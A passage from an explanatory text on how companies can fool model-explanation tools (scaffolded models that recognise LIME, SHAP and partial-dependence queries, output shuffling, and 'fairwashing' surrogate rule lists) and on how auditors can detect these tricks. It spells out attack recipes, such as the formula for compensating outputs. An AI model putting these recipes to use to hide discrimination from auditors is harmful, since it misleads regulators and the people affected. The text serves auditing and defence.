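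On the scaffolded model, the first switch from the woman's values changes the output from 0 to ψ, a rise of 0.5 on average. The last switch changes it from ψ to 1, another average rise of 0.5. Between them, the output changes only when u switches, and those changes cancel out over many people. Each feature is equally likely to come first or last, so each of the ten has a signed average of 0.1.

Sex has lost nine tenths of its score, but the ten equal bars still add up to the gap between men and women. This pattern is odd because it attributes the gap to features that may not differ between the sexes at all. A chart of average magnitudes looks more natural, with 0.45 for u and 0.10 for each of the others, because u's positive and negative contributions no longer cancel. An auditor who suspects a scaffold should ask for the signed chart and compare its total with the gap in real outcomes. If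 the total is smaller, someone has changed more than the model's answers to artificial queries. A careful company would also choose a harmless rule that uses a feature correlated with sex, such as income, which could then plausibly account for the gap.

### Flattening a partial dependence plot

Xin and colleagues extended the scaffold from yes-or-no decisions to numerical predictions, and from single explanations to PDPs. A company that wants to deceive with a PDP can choose the curve it wants and calculate the answers that will produce it, rather than just giving harmless answers.

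At each plotted value v, let λ be the share of the altered rows that the recogniser flags as unlikely, and let ρ be the original model's average output on the rest. If the scaffolded model outputs γ for every flagged row, the curve's height is

(1 − λ) · ρ + λ · γ

For a target height T, the company therefore sets

γ = [T − (1 − λ) · ρ] / λ

The model's outputs on the unlikely rows offset its outputs on the likely ones, so that the overall average matches the target. Suppose the target is 0.142 insurance claims per driver and that, at age 80, the average output on the likely rows, ρ, is 0.160. If 40% of the altered rows look unlikely, the output on those rows, γ, must be 0.115, which is plausible. If only 10% do, γ must be −0.02, a negative number of claims. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the compensating output can fall outside the possible range.

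Unlike Slack and colleagues, they trained their recogniser to separate real rows from rows in which they had drawn each feature independently at random. They did not treat every row used to compute the PDP as artificial, because changing a driver's age from 40 to 41 usually gives a believable driver. The random values all came from the data, so the recogniser had to learn which values go together and could not rely on giveaways such as fractional ages. They suggest that such giveaways partly explain why LIME was so easy to fool.

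Manipulating two plots at once is harder, because the same unlikely row might need one prediction for the age plot and another for the vehicle-value plot. Xin and colleagues added a second classifier that predicts which feature the analyst has overwritten. If either classifier classifies a row as real, the model returns its original prediction.

One test of the manipulation used about 100,000 French car insurance records with 14 features. Driver age's strongest correlation with another feature was 0.92. Huang's *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you* reproduces figures from the 2025 journal version. In these figures, the original partial dependence plot (PDP) for age rises from 0.140 to 0.160 predicted claims, an increase of about 14%. After the manipulation, the plot is nearly flat at about 0.142, although the predictions for real drivers remain largely unchanged.

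Xin and colleagues also flattened the plots for age and race on COMPAS, where they had fewer than 6,000 records and the strongest correlation with age was −0.58. Before the attack, the model predicted less reoffending by older people and by people of Asian and Native American descent.

Many weak correlations between features can together be enough for the manipulation to work. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair, the outcome depended equally on the first five features and not at all on the sixth. Xin and colleagues tried to produce a flat curve for the first feature and a rising one for the sixth. They largely succeeded, although some unintended curvature remained because the second classifier often made mistakes near the features' average values. The manipulated model gave the same output as the original for 92.09% of the held-out rows.

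That leaves about 8% of real cases with a possibly different prediction, which is more than "almost all" in the paper's abstract suggests. The company can reduce this share by requiring the recogniser to be more certain before it flags a row, but then it has fewer rows it can use to distort the curve. The results on both real datasets generally show this trade-off. In these experiments, the attacker had all the relevant information and the regulator could not inspect the code.

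### Why partial dependence is exposed

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, whose bound on altered data appeared in the section on PDPs, have a matching result for altered models. If f is the original model and e the modified one, their partial dependence curves satisfy

|PD_f(v) − PD_e(v)| ≤ the largest |f(x) − e(x)| over all inputs x

This follows because each curve is an average of outputs, and an average can't change by more than the largest change in any of its terms. But "all inputs" includes people who don't exist, and a company can make the difference for those inputs as large as it likes without affecting any customer.

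Conditional dependence, which uses only rows whose real value is close to v, has a tighter bound:

|CD_f(v) − CD_e(v)| ≤ the largest |f(x) − e(x)| over realistic inputs x

In the town where sex and job coincide, models A and B differ by 1 on the imaginary rows and agree on the real ones. Their PDPs can therefore differ, and they do, by 0.5 at each end. Their conditional dependence plots have to be the same, and both show 0 for women and 1 for men.

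Conditional dependence is not the better plot for every purpose. It shows a large effect for sex in model B, which doesn't use sex. Xin and colleagues note the same weakness and consider such plots of limited use for finding a feature's own effect. In the earlier experiments with altered data, conditional dependence was also easier to manipulate than partial dependence. For a recorded category such as sex, the conditional plot shows each group's average outcome, which an auditor can compute without explanation software.

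She can get a more useful limit for the PDP by counting the unlikely rows. If the scaffold changes the output for only a share λ of the rows at v, and outputs lie between 0 and 1, the curve can move by at most λ at that value. In the town, half of the rows are imaginary at each value, so the limit is 0.5, which is how much the two curves differ.

To estimate λ, she can train her own classifier on real and scrambled rows, as the company would, and count how many of the PDP's rows it flags at each value. If it flags 5% of the rows at age 40 and 60% at age 80, the curve is much better evidence at 40 than at 80. This assumes that the two classifiers would flag roughly the same rows. The company could also change its answers to rows she considers realistic, but the more of these it changes, the more decisions about actual people it is likely to alter.

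### Hiding a feature without a recogniser

A company can also retrain the model so that a feature seems not to matter. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues continued training a neural network with an added penalty on its sensitivity to small changes in a chosen feature. The network's accuracy changed little, but several popular explanation methods then gave the feature a low score.

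A small slope does not prove that a feature has little effect. Suppose that sex enters a model through the term 3s² − 2s³, where s is 0 for women and 1 for men. The slope is 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both 0 and 1, so a method that measures slopes at real people's values would show no effect of sex. But the term is 0 for women and 1 for men. Changing the recorded value from 0 to 1 would reveal this effect, because this model has no recogniser to make it answer artificial queries differently.

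A third approach, used in Yuan and Dasgupta's *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024), shuffles a trained model's outputs among people in a way that depends on the protected feature. Unlike a scaffold, this requires no knowledge of how real data are distributed. The paper proves that exact Shapley values cannot detect the shuffling, although the software that estimates them sometimes does. The adjustable attacks in *The Unseen Hand*, mentioned in the section on SHAP, are of the same kind. If people actually receive the shuffled outputs, those outputs can still be compared between groups.

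### Traces in the individual curves

A scaffold used to manipulate a PDP can show up in the ICE curves. In Xin and colleagues' method, the compensating answer depends only on the plotted value, so all flagged rows get the same output at a given value. In the example above, 40% of the curves would pass through exactly 0.115 at age 80. An applicant's curve may also jump when the overwritten age becomes implausible for that person, then jump back.

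Xin and colleagues found such anomalies after their attack on COMPAS, but only when they drew all the curves. Analysts often draw lines for the 10th and 90th percentiles to keep a chart readable, but these lines showed much less. The researchers warn that an attacker might vary the answers to make the curves look more natural. An auditor should therefore ask for the numbers behind the plot as well as the plot itself, and check whether many rows share the same value.

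They also propose comparing the PDP with a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature. The auditor fits it to the suspect model's outputs on real rows, where the scaffold gives its true predictions. If the fitted curve for age rises while the PDP is flat, the difference needs explaining. A genuine interaction between features can also cause this difference, without any manipulation. If age and driving experience are almost interchangeable in the data, the additive model may divide the effect between them arbitrarily.

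A table of the correlations between features shows which features an attack could exploit most easily. The simulation with correlations of 0.3 shows that low correlations alone do not rule out an attack, especially when there are many features.

### Comparing real people

A company gains from building a scaffolded model only if the model discriminates against real people. The most direct check is therefore to run real, unaltered records through the model and compare the outputs for the groups concerned. Huang and Hooker recommend testing real customer groups this way, for example by age band, location or vehicle type, though they concede that it is harder than reading a plot.

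The results of Slack and colleagues allow a calculation of what this check would have found. Their biased model output 1 for everybody in one group and 0 for everybody in the other, a gap of 1. If the scaffolded version disagrees with it on a share d₁ of the first group and d₀ of the second, the gap becomes

1 − d₁ − d₀

If disagreements were equally common in both groups, the scaffolds built for SHAP would still have had gaps of about 0.82 on COMPAS, 0.60 on German Credit and 0.50 on Communities and Crime. The scaffolds built for LIME agreed with the biased model on every held-out case, so their gap would have been 1. With 200 people in each group, sampling error is at most about 0.10, so even the 0.50 gap would have been easy to detect.

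The comparison shows that outcomes differ but not why. In the invented town, models A and B have the same gap in outcomes, although only model A uses sex as an input.

A scaffold can also evade the earlier test of switching only the recorded sex, because the changed record may be an artificial query. For example, changing the office worker's sex turns her record from (0,0) into (1,0). Model B outputs 0 for both, so it passes the test. A company could build a scaffold that does the same by inferring the person's real sex from the other features whenever the recorded sex doesn't fit them, then returning that person's usual score. An unchanged output is therefore reassuring only if the altered records are believable.

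Matched pairs of real records avoid the problem. For each woman in the data, the auditor looks for a man with nearly the same income, job, debts and payment history, and submits both records unchanged. The scaffold then has no artificial row to detect. If it still gives its harmless answers, real applicants receive them too, and the discrimination shrinks. On COMPAS, the biased model used only race, so two defendants with matching criminal records but different races would usually have received opposite predictions.

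Even close matches differ slightly, and those small differences can affect the output of a complicated model. The auditor can estimate this effect by also matching women with women and men with men, equally closely, and seeing how much their scores differ. If women score 12 points lower than their male matches on average, while same-sex pairs differ by only 2 or 3 points in either direction, the small differences left after matching probably don't explain the gap. The auditor should also check that the men aren't systematically richer than the women they are matched with.

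Matches are scarcest where a scaffold can distort the PDP most. If sex and job almost coincide, most of the PDP's rows for the opposite sex are implausible, and hardly any real man resembles a real woman. The town has no matched pairs. The auditor can then report the gap in outcomes and say that the data can't separate the effect of sex from that of the job, which is more accurate than trusting a flat curve.

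The result of an outcome test also depends on the test's design. The Actuaries Institute, the Australian professional body, reports work in which standard regulatory audit methods flagged none of 34 car insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination. Corrected methods found a statistically significant effect for all 34, and for 16 of them it exceeded the threshold for substantive discrimination. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore report which comparison she made and how large an effect it could have missed.

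Sometimes she can't make the comparison. The company may refuse to release individual outputs, or she may have only the genuine records it selects. Many organisations do not record race, so she would have to obtain it elsewhere or estimate it, with errors that may hide a gap. Some groups are too small for a clear result. A rejected applicant who receives only his own explanation has nobody to compare himself with. The comparison is easier if the model has not yet made any decisions, because she can run past applications through it. Even then, the test is valid only if those answers come from the model the company will use and the company can't recognise her queries by other means, such as the account she uses.

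## Using explanation methods designed to resist scaffolded models

An auditor who can't compare enough real people may still have to rely on an explainer. She can choose one whose queries look more like real cases, screen the queries before using the answers, or combine several explainers. All of these have drawbacks, such as needing extra data or queries, or changing what the scores mean. The published success rates depend heavily on whether the researchers let the attacker train against the new explainer, as a company that knows the auditor's software could.

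### Generating more realistic queries

SHAP ignores how features vary together when it substitutes values. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) give the example of a large house assigned the price of a small one, which a scaffold's recogniser can easily identify as artificial. They therefore take the substitute values from a data generator, which learns from real rows how features vary together and produces new rows with similar patterns.

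Their most successful generator uses decision trees. To create a row, it picks a tree at random and follows one path through it, setting a feature's value at each branch. It then fills in the remaining features with values common among the real rows that follow the same path. The modified LIME queries the model on complete generated rows and gives more weight to those close to the case being explained. The modified SHAP still mixes two rows, but one now comes from the generator.

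Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling real rows and feature orders. IME is slower than SHAP because it needs a separate sample for each feature.

The attack used the scaffold from the previous section on the same three datasets. The table shows how often each explainer ranked that feature first when the harmless rule used one other feature.

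| Explainer | Rows used to train the recogniser | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | Ordinary LIME rows | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME with tree generator | Ordinary LIME rows | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LIME with tree generator | Tree-generated rows | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Ordinary SHAP | Ordinary SHAP rows | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| SHAP with tree generator | Ordinary SHAP rows | 93% | 28% | 24% |
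| SHAP with tree generator | Tree-generated rows | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary IME | Ordinary IME rows | 77% | 67% | 8% |

The generator helped LIME greatly on two datasets but not at all on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute this to how closely the dataset's 100 features are linked. For example, the shares of different ethnic groups in a community must add up to one. A generator is unlikely to reproduce such rules exactly, and a recogniser can learn to detect the violations.

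Once the attacker adapted, SHAP with the generator did worse on all three datasets than ordinary SHAP did against the attack designed for it, except with two unrelated features on COMPAS, where it still did better (50% against 33%). Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is because SHAP inserts generated values into a real row, which can still produce an unlikely combination, whereas LIME uses complete generated rows. They also note that even a few correct explanations would be enough to alert an auditor. A rate of 20% on COMPAS means correct explanations for about 125 defendants, but on German Credit the adapted attack fooled SHAP for all 100 people tested.

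LIME's perfect result on COMPAS did not hold in a second experiment, in which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied how certain the recogniser had to be that a row was real before the model used race. At the usual threshold of 0.5, LIME with the tree generator ranked race first in 75% of cases. At 0.6 it never did. But the higher threshold also made the model discriminate much less, because it now used race for only 28% of defendants, down from 54%. If this share was the same for both groups, the average gap between their predictions would still have been about 0.28, which a comparison of a few hundred real people would detect.

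The generator needs good training data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the data behind sensitive models, but if the company supplies altered rows, the generator will learn from those. The new queries also change the explanations of unmanipulated models. For a random forest on COMPAS, LIME's scores changed by an average of 0.12 per feature and SHAP's by 0.03. An auditor who switches to the modified LIME therefore can't treat a difference from the company's LIME chart as evidence of cheating.

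### Conditional Shapley values

Instead of trying to make artificial rows look real, the auditor can define the scores using real cases only. For each set S of features still present, a conditional Shapley value uses

v(S) = the average of f over real people who match the explained case on S

Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP uses this average. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue for returning to it. The data manifold is the set of feature combinations that occur in real cases. Two models that give the same outputs for all of these combinations have the same v(S) for every S, so they get the same scores whatever they output for other inputs.

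In the town where all the women work in offices and all the men in warehouses, this gives model A, which uses sex, and model B, which uses the job, the same explanation. For a man, either feature alone shows that the output is 1 rather than the town's average of 0.5, so sex and job each get an attribution of 0.25 in both models.

Frye and colleagues tested the idea on US census data with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They continued training it with a penalty for depending on sex, and the new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Ordinary SHAP gave sex a global score of zero in the new network, while the conditional scores for the two networks were similar. The attack targeted the network's direct dependence on sex, so it doesn't show whether a company could manipulate the conditional scores if it targeted them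 instead.

Such a company could not change exact conditional scores by altering only the model's answers to unrealistic inputs. But the auditor has to estimate these scores, because few people match a given applicant on ten features at once. Frye and colleagues propose two ways to do so. One is to train a generator to fill in the absent features given the present ones, so the auditor again queries the model on artificial rows that a recogniser might identify.

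The other method trains a second model to predict f's output for real people from only some of their features, hiding a different random selection each time. If the second model is trained to minimize squared error, its best possible prediction is exactly v(S). This is safer against a scaffold because f only processes unaltered records. However, the auditor must train the second model well, since its errors become errors in the explanation.

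She can't get these scores just by choosing Tree SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The conditional scores agreed with those gains, but Tree SHAP's scores roughly followed the ordinary SHAP scores.

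Other manipulations remain possible. Laberge and colleagues did not try their selected-background attack on conditional scores, so their results don't show whether these scores resist it. Yuan and Dasgupta state in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* that an attacker can also exploit the averaging in Shapley methods that use other definitions of v(S) to construct shuffling attacks.

### A score for a feature the model never reads

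The main objection to conditional scores is that they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a model outputs z, which is 1 for applicants with a warehouse job and 0 for everyone else. Half the applicants are men (s = 1), and half have z = 1. Among men, 80% have a warehouse job, compared with 20% of women. The case to explain is a man with a warehouse job, for whom the model outputs 1.

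The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Knowing only that he is a man raises it to 0.8, because 80% of men have z = 1. Knowing his job raises it to 1, and also knowing his sex doesn't change it further.

| Order of switching | Change due to s | Change due to z |
|---|---|---|
| s, then z | 0.5 to 0.8: +0.3 | 0.8 to 1: +0.2 |
| z, then s | 1 to 1: 0 | 0.5 to 1: +0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | **+0.15** | **+0.35** |

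Ordinary SHAP, with the whole population as the background, gives s a score of 0 and z a score of 0.5. The score of 0 is correct, because the model doesn't read s. The conditional score of 0.15 arises because a person's sex helps to predict the output. An auditor who took it as proof that the model reads sex would wrongly accuse the company.

Conditional scores can also make a feature that the model uses directly look unimportant. Suppose the model adds 0.6 to every man's score and subtracts 1 from the score of anyone with a warehouse job. Men are more likely to have warehouse jobs, and the penalty offsets their bonus so that men and women have the same average score. For the same man, ordinary SHAP gives sex a score of +0.30, but the conditional score is only +0.06.

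Frye and colleagues reply that direct use can be the wrong thing to look for. A company can remove sex from a model's formula and infer it from the other features, with almost no change in the decisions, as in their census experiment. Ordinary SHAP would then give sex a score of zero, even though the decisions are just as biased. They also doubt that ordinary SHAP reliably measures direct use, because it evaluates complex models on inputs unlike their training data.

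To illustrate the second point, they made 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features, 1% of which were outliers because their first five features broke the usual pattern. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. Yet ordinary SHAP failed to rank those five features highest for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds when there was more. The conditional scores were wrong far less often. The researchers could calculate the averages directly because they knew the true distribution, which an auditor with real data can't do.

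Their reply is convincing if the audit is meant to test whether the decision about a person reveals something about their sex. It doesn't show whether the company broke a rule against using sex as an input, or whether a legitimate feature explains the connection. An auditor can calculate both scores and report them separately. If ordinary SHAP assigns no importance to sex and the conditional score is large, she should look for a proxy or a scaffold before deciding which is responsible.

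### Knockoff imputation

Knockoff imputation avoids giving credit to features the model doesn't use. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a row that preserves the relationships between features. Swapping any group of features between the original rows and their knockoffs must not change the distribution of the combined data. So if an auditor keeps some of each applicant's values and takes the rest from that applicant's knockoff, the mixed rows will be distributed like real ones.

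SHAP needs this, and the same knockoff works for every possible set of absent features. The auditor uses the applicant's knockoff as the baseline and calculates Shapley values in the usual way. A feature the model never uses gets a score of zero, because switching it from the knockoff's value to the real one can't change the output.

The scores now compare each applicant with a similar artificial person instead of the average applicant. In the town where sex and job always go together, a valid knockoff of any resident must be an exact copy of that resident. Switching the values then changes nothing, so every feature scores zero in both model A and model B. The method avoids unrealistic queries, but it can't identify which features the model uses.

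The argument also assumes perfect knockoffs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) explains that knockoffs were originally meant to select relevant features while limiting the share of false discoveries, and that they match the real distribution only under conditions that most realistic cases don't meet. Before relying on knockoffs, an auditor should therefore train a classifier to separate the mixed rows from real ones. If her classifier can tell them apart, a company's recogniser probably can too.

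### Screening the explainer's queries

A scaffold has to change its outputs somewhere between real rows and artificial ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe a way to detect this change. The auditor collects real rows and records the model's outputs for them. For each query from LIME or SHAP, she then finds the nearest real rows (15 in the experiments) and checks whether the model gave them the same output as the query.

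Let d_same be the distance to the neighbours with the same output and d_other the distance to those with a different one. The experiments used the largest distance in each group. The query's score is

d_other / (d_other + d_same)

If d_other is 1 and d_same is 3, the score is 0.25, which is suspicious because people with the opposite output are closer. The score is 1 if all the neighbours share the query's output and 0 if none do.

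To detect a scaffold, the auditor compares the scores of the explainer's queries with those of real rows she has set aside. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the areas under two cumulative curves, which amounts to subtracting the queries' average score from the real rows' average score. A large difference suggests that the model treats queries unusually. They tested the method with scaffolds like those of Slack and colleagues, on the same three datasets.

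| Difference in scores | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, no scaffold | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| LIME, scaffold | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, no scaffold | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, scaffold | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates all the scaffolded models from the honest ones. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The two results that set these LIME limits had standard deviations of about 0.01 over ten repetitions, so an auditor could easily get a false alarm or miss a scaffold. She would also have to choose the threshold without knowing which models were honest, so she should first run the test on honest models trained on similar data.

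An auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding queries with low scores and generating new ones until she has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the result by the rank correlation between the explanation and the features the model used. On COMPAS with SHAP, the scaffold lowered the correlation from 0.29 to 0.24. Filtering the queries raised it to 0.28 when the harmless rule used one feature and 0.26 when it used two. On German Credit, it rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

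This measure doesn't show how often the hidden feature returned to first place, but an appendix to *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* does, in charts of the three top-ranked features. The appendix reports one partial failure, with LIME on Communities and Crime, where the filter raised the sensitive feature to second place more often but not to first. The detector still flagged that model.

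Carmichael and Scheirer did not let the attacker adapt to the filter. A company could choose a harmless rule that usually agrees with the biased model near real cases, which would leave fewer suspicious answers. It could also use the scaffold only occasionally, a possibility they didn't test. To keep a company from recognising an audit by its many similar queries in a row, Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people.

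The filter doesn't need many genuine reference rows. On COMPAS, it worked almost as well with 10% of the data as with all of it. Queries can be a bigger obstacle, since the auditor has to pay for or negotiate access to the model and may need to send them slowly to avoid attracting attention. A low score doesn't prove deception, because the outputs of honest models can also change abruptly.

Carmichael and Scheirer mention two related defences that make the queries more realistic. Neighborhood SHAP uses reference rows close to the explained case, though it is unclear how good its explanations are compared with ordinary SHAP's. CLIME lets an expert write rules that exclude impossible combinations, but it needs discrete data and someone who knows the rules.

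### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Combining existing explainers looks like less work, because an auditor can often run them already. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to weak recognisers with SHAP's more gradual failure against strong ones.

They tested this on COMPAS, with recognisers of varying quality. SHLIME's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually. In their replication, LIME alone also worked until about 0.75 but then failed abruptly, so the gain is small. SHLIME also leaves the auditor exposed to strong recognisers. Those that Carmichael and Scheirer built against LIME distinguished real from artificial rows with about 99% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of row.

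Chauhan and colleagues used recognisers trained against LIME or SHAP, but none trained against the combination of the two. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison with either explainer alone.

Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also means that fooling one explainer is enough to hide a feature. If a scaffold reduces LIME's weight on race to 0, as in the earlier COMPAS example, the product is 0 however large the SHAP score is. SHAP scores can also be negative, and two negative scores have a positive product. Chauhan and colleagues justify multiplication partly by saying, incorrectly, that SHAP scores lie between 0 and 1. An auditor would do better to show the two explanations side by side and investigate any sensitive feature that ranks highly in either.

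### Plots that stay closer to the data

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot produces a global curve by changing each applicant's value only slightly, so a scaffold is less able to return false outputs than with a partial dependence plot (PDP). This advantage disappears for a feature with two values, such as recorded sex, because the smallest possible change is from one value to the other, which produces the same artificial rows as a PDP.

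A conditional plot uses only real rows but, like a conditional Shapley value, includes the effects of correlated features. In the example where the model uses only z, the plot would show 0.2 for women and 0.8 for men.

Both plots still depend on the supplied rows, and an attacker may need to alter fewer rows than for a PDP (see the section on PDPs). An auditor who switches from a PDP to guard against a scaffold may therefore make it easier for the company to deceive her with altered data. She should switch only if she trusts the rows more than the model's answers to artificial queries.

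### Choosing a method

The table assumes that the auditor is querying the model the company really uses.

| Question | Suitable method | Manipulation it resists | Manipulation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond to this feature on believable inputs? | LIME or SHAP with generated rows, or IME | Scaffolds trained on ordinary explainer queries, on some datasets | Scaffolds trained on the new queries; altered data used to train the generator |
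| Does this feature help to predict the model's decisions, whether or not the model reads it? | Conditional Shapley values estimated from unaltered records | Changes to the model's answers on unrealistic inputs | Altered or selected rows; shuffled outputs |
| Does the model respond to this feature when its value changes to that of a similar person? | Knockoff imputation, if the knockoffs pass a classifier test | Scaffolds that can't distinguish the mixed rows from real ones | Altered data used to make the knockoffs; better recognisers |
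| Does the model treat the explainer's queries unusually? | Carmichael and Scheirer's detector, preferably with SHAP | The standard scaffold | Occasional use of a scaffold; harmless answers that resemble those for nearby real cases |
| Which feature might a scaffold be hiding? | Filtered queries, with LIME and SHAP shown separately | Scaffolds whose answers stand out, or that fool only one explainer | Scaffolds trained against the filter and both explainers |
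| How does the output change as a numerical feature increases slightly? | ALE plot | Scaffolds that change only very unlikely rows | A few altered rows in one interval |
| What average output do real people with each value receive? | Conditional plot | Any scaffold that leaves real decisions unchanged | Altered or selected rows |

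## Checking a simple model offered as the explanation of a complex one

A company may hand over a second model that anyone can read, instead of a plot or a set of scores. For instance, a bank might claim that its black box behaves like three if-then rules about income, debts and past defaults. To produce such a model, the bank runs the black box on a set of people, records the decisions and fits a short rule list, a small decision tree or a weighted sum of features to them. The result is a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of people for whom it makes the same decision as the black box.

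Many simple models imitate the same black box about equally well, so the company can mislead an auditor by picking a surrogate that looks fair, without altering any data or building a scaffold. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) automated the search for such a surrogate. They used "fairwashing" to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness.

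### How 90% agreement can hide a 20-point gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank whose black box approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The table compares two surrogates whose decisions each differ from the black box's on 20 of the 200 applicants.

| | Black box | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Women approved | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 16 | 0 |
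| Men: black box approves, surrogate refuses | – | 6 | 10 |
| Men: black box refuses, surrogate approves | – | 4 | 0 |
| Women: black box approves, surrogate refuses | – | 4 | 0 |
| Women: black box refuses, surrogate approves | – | 6 | 10 |
| Fidelity | – | 90% | 90% |

Surrogate A disagrees with the black box on one in ten people, regardless of their sex or the black box's decision, and most of the gap in approval rates between men and women remains. Surrogate B makes only errors that help close the gap. An auditor who saw only Surrogate B's rules and fidelity would conclude that the bank approves men and women equally often.

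A surrogate can remove a gap in approval rates with fewer disagreements when one group is small, because it only has to depart from the black box for that group. If the smaller group makes up a share p of the applicants, the surrogate can remove a gap G by disagreeing with the black box on a share p · G of all cases. For a gap of 0.2, that is 10% of cases when the groups are the same size. With 900 men and 100 women, the surrogate only has to approve 20 more women than the black box does, so its overall fidelity is 98%.

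### Searching for a fair-looking rule list

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues call their search program LaundryML. It looks for rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the case. It prefers the lists that make this sum small:

(1 − β) · (1 − fidelity) + β · gap + λ · K

K is the number of rules, λ is the penalty per rule, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of a small gap relative to high fidelity. Without the rule penalty, surrogates A and B both score 0.10 when β is 0. When β is 0.5, A scores 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 and B scores 0.05, so the search ranks B ahead of A.

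After finding the best list, LaundryML forbids one of its conditions at a time and searches again, which gives the company alternatives. LaundryML needs only the black box's decisions. The researchers tried it on random forests trained on the Adult and COMPAS data, generating 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of β and λ. From the lists whose gap was at most half the black box's, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

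| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive feature | Gender | Race |
| Gap of the black box | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Gap if the same number of errors were evenly spread | 0.106 | 0.084 |

The last row is a calculation that helps to judge the results. If a surrogate errs at the same rate e for everyone, as surrogate A does, a group that the black box approves at rate m gets the approval rate

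m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e = e + m(1 − 2e)

Evenly spread errors at rate e therefore multiply the gap between two groups by 1 − 2e. On Adult, the chosen list hides much more of the gap than such errors would, which is good evidence that a search can make an unfair model look fair. On COMPAS, the list contradicts the black box for one defendant in four, and evenly spread errors at that rate would have produced almost the same gap. An auditor could reject the COMPAS surrogate for its low fidelity alone.

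Aïvodji and colleagues also ran a separate auditing tool, FairML, which ranks features by their influence on a model. On the Adult dataset, gender ranked second in the black box but last in the surrogate, and on COMPAS, race dropped from fifth to thirteenth. These rankings are correct for the surrogates, so an auditor who runs FairML on a surrogate instead of the black box would be falsely reassured.

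A company can also prepare a separate surrogate for each person who complains. The researchers tested this on 2,634 women in the Adult data and 285 Black defendants in COMPAS, all of whom had received unfavourable predictions. For each person, they looked for a rule list that gave the same decision as the black box and had a small gap among the most similar people. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no gap for every woman and a list with at most half the black box's gap for every defendant. Complainants can defend themselves by comparing their explanations. If the list that explains one woman's refusal would have approved another woman whom the bank also refused, it doesn't describe how the bank decides in general.

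### Looking at whom the surrogate gets wrong

The first check is to compute fidelity separately for each group. In the example with 900 men and 100 women, this reveals a clear gap, with fidelity of 100% for the men and 80% for the women. But with 100 of each, surrogates A and B both agree with the black box on 90% of the men and 90% of the women, so the auditor must also look at the direction of the disagreements.

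For each sex, let r be the share of people whom the black box approves and the surrogate refuses, and let a be the share whom the black box refuses and the surrogate approves. The surrogate's approval rate in that group is the black box's rate plus a minus r. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's for both models gives

hidden gap = (r_men − a_men) + (a_women − r_women)

For surrogate B this is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, the whole gap, and for surrogate A it is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The formula is exact, so whenever a surrogate shrinks the gap, the change shows up in these four numbers.

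An auditor who has everybody's sex and actual decision can already calculate the gap between the black box's approval rates for men and women. The breakdown also identifies the people for whom the explanation is false. Surrogate B would have approved ten women whom the bank refused, so its rules can't be the reason for refusing them. A refused applicant can check her own case by running her details through the rule list, without statistics or anyone else's records.

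When the groups are small, the directions of the disagreements are only limited evidence of intent. Suppose that seven of the ten disagreements about men are refusals and seven of the ten about women are approvals. The surrogate's gap is then 12 points instead of 20. A pattern at least this lopsided would arise about 9% of the time even if the direction of an error had nothing to do with sex.

### New applicants and updated models

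In the first experiments with LaundryML, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group used to build the surrogate. This suggested that an auditor could catch a dishonest company by testing the surrogate on a second group that the company has never seen. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on four datasets, with four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of unfairness.

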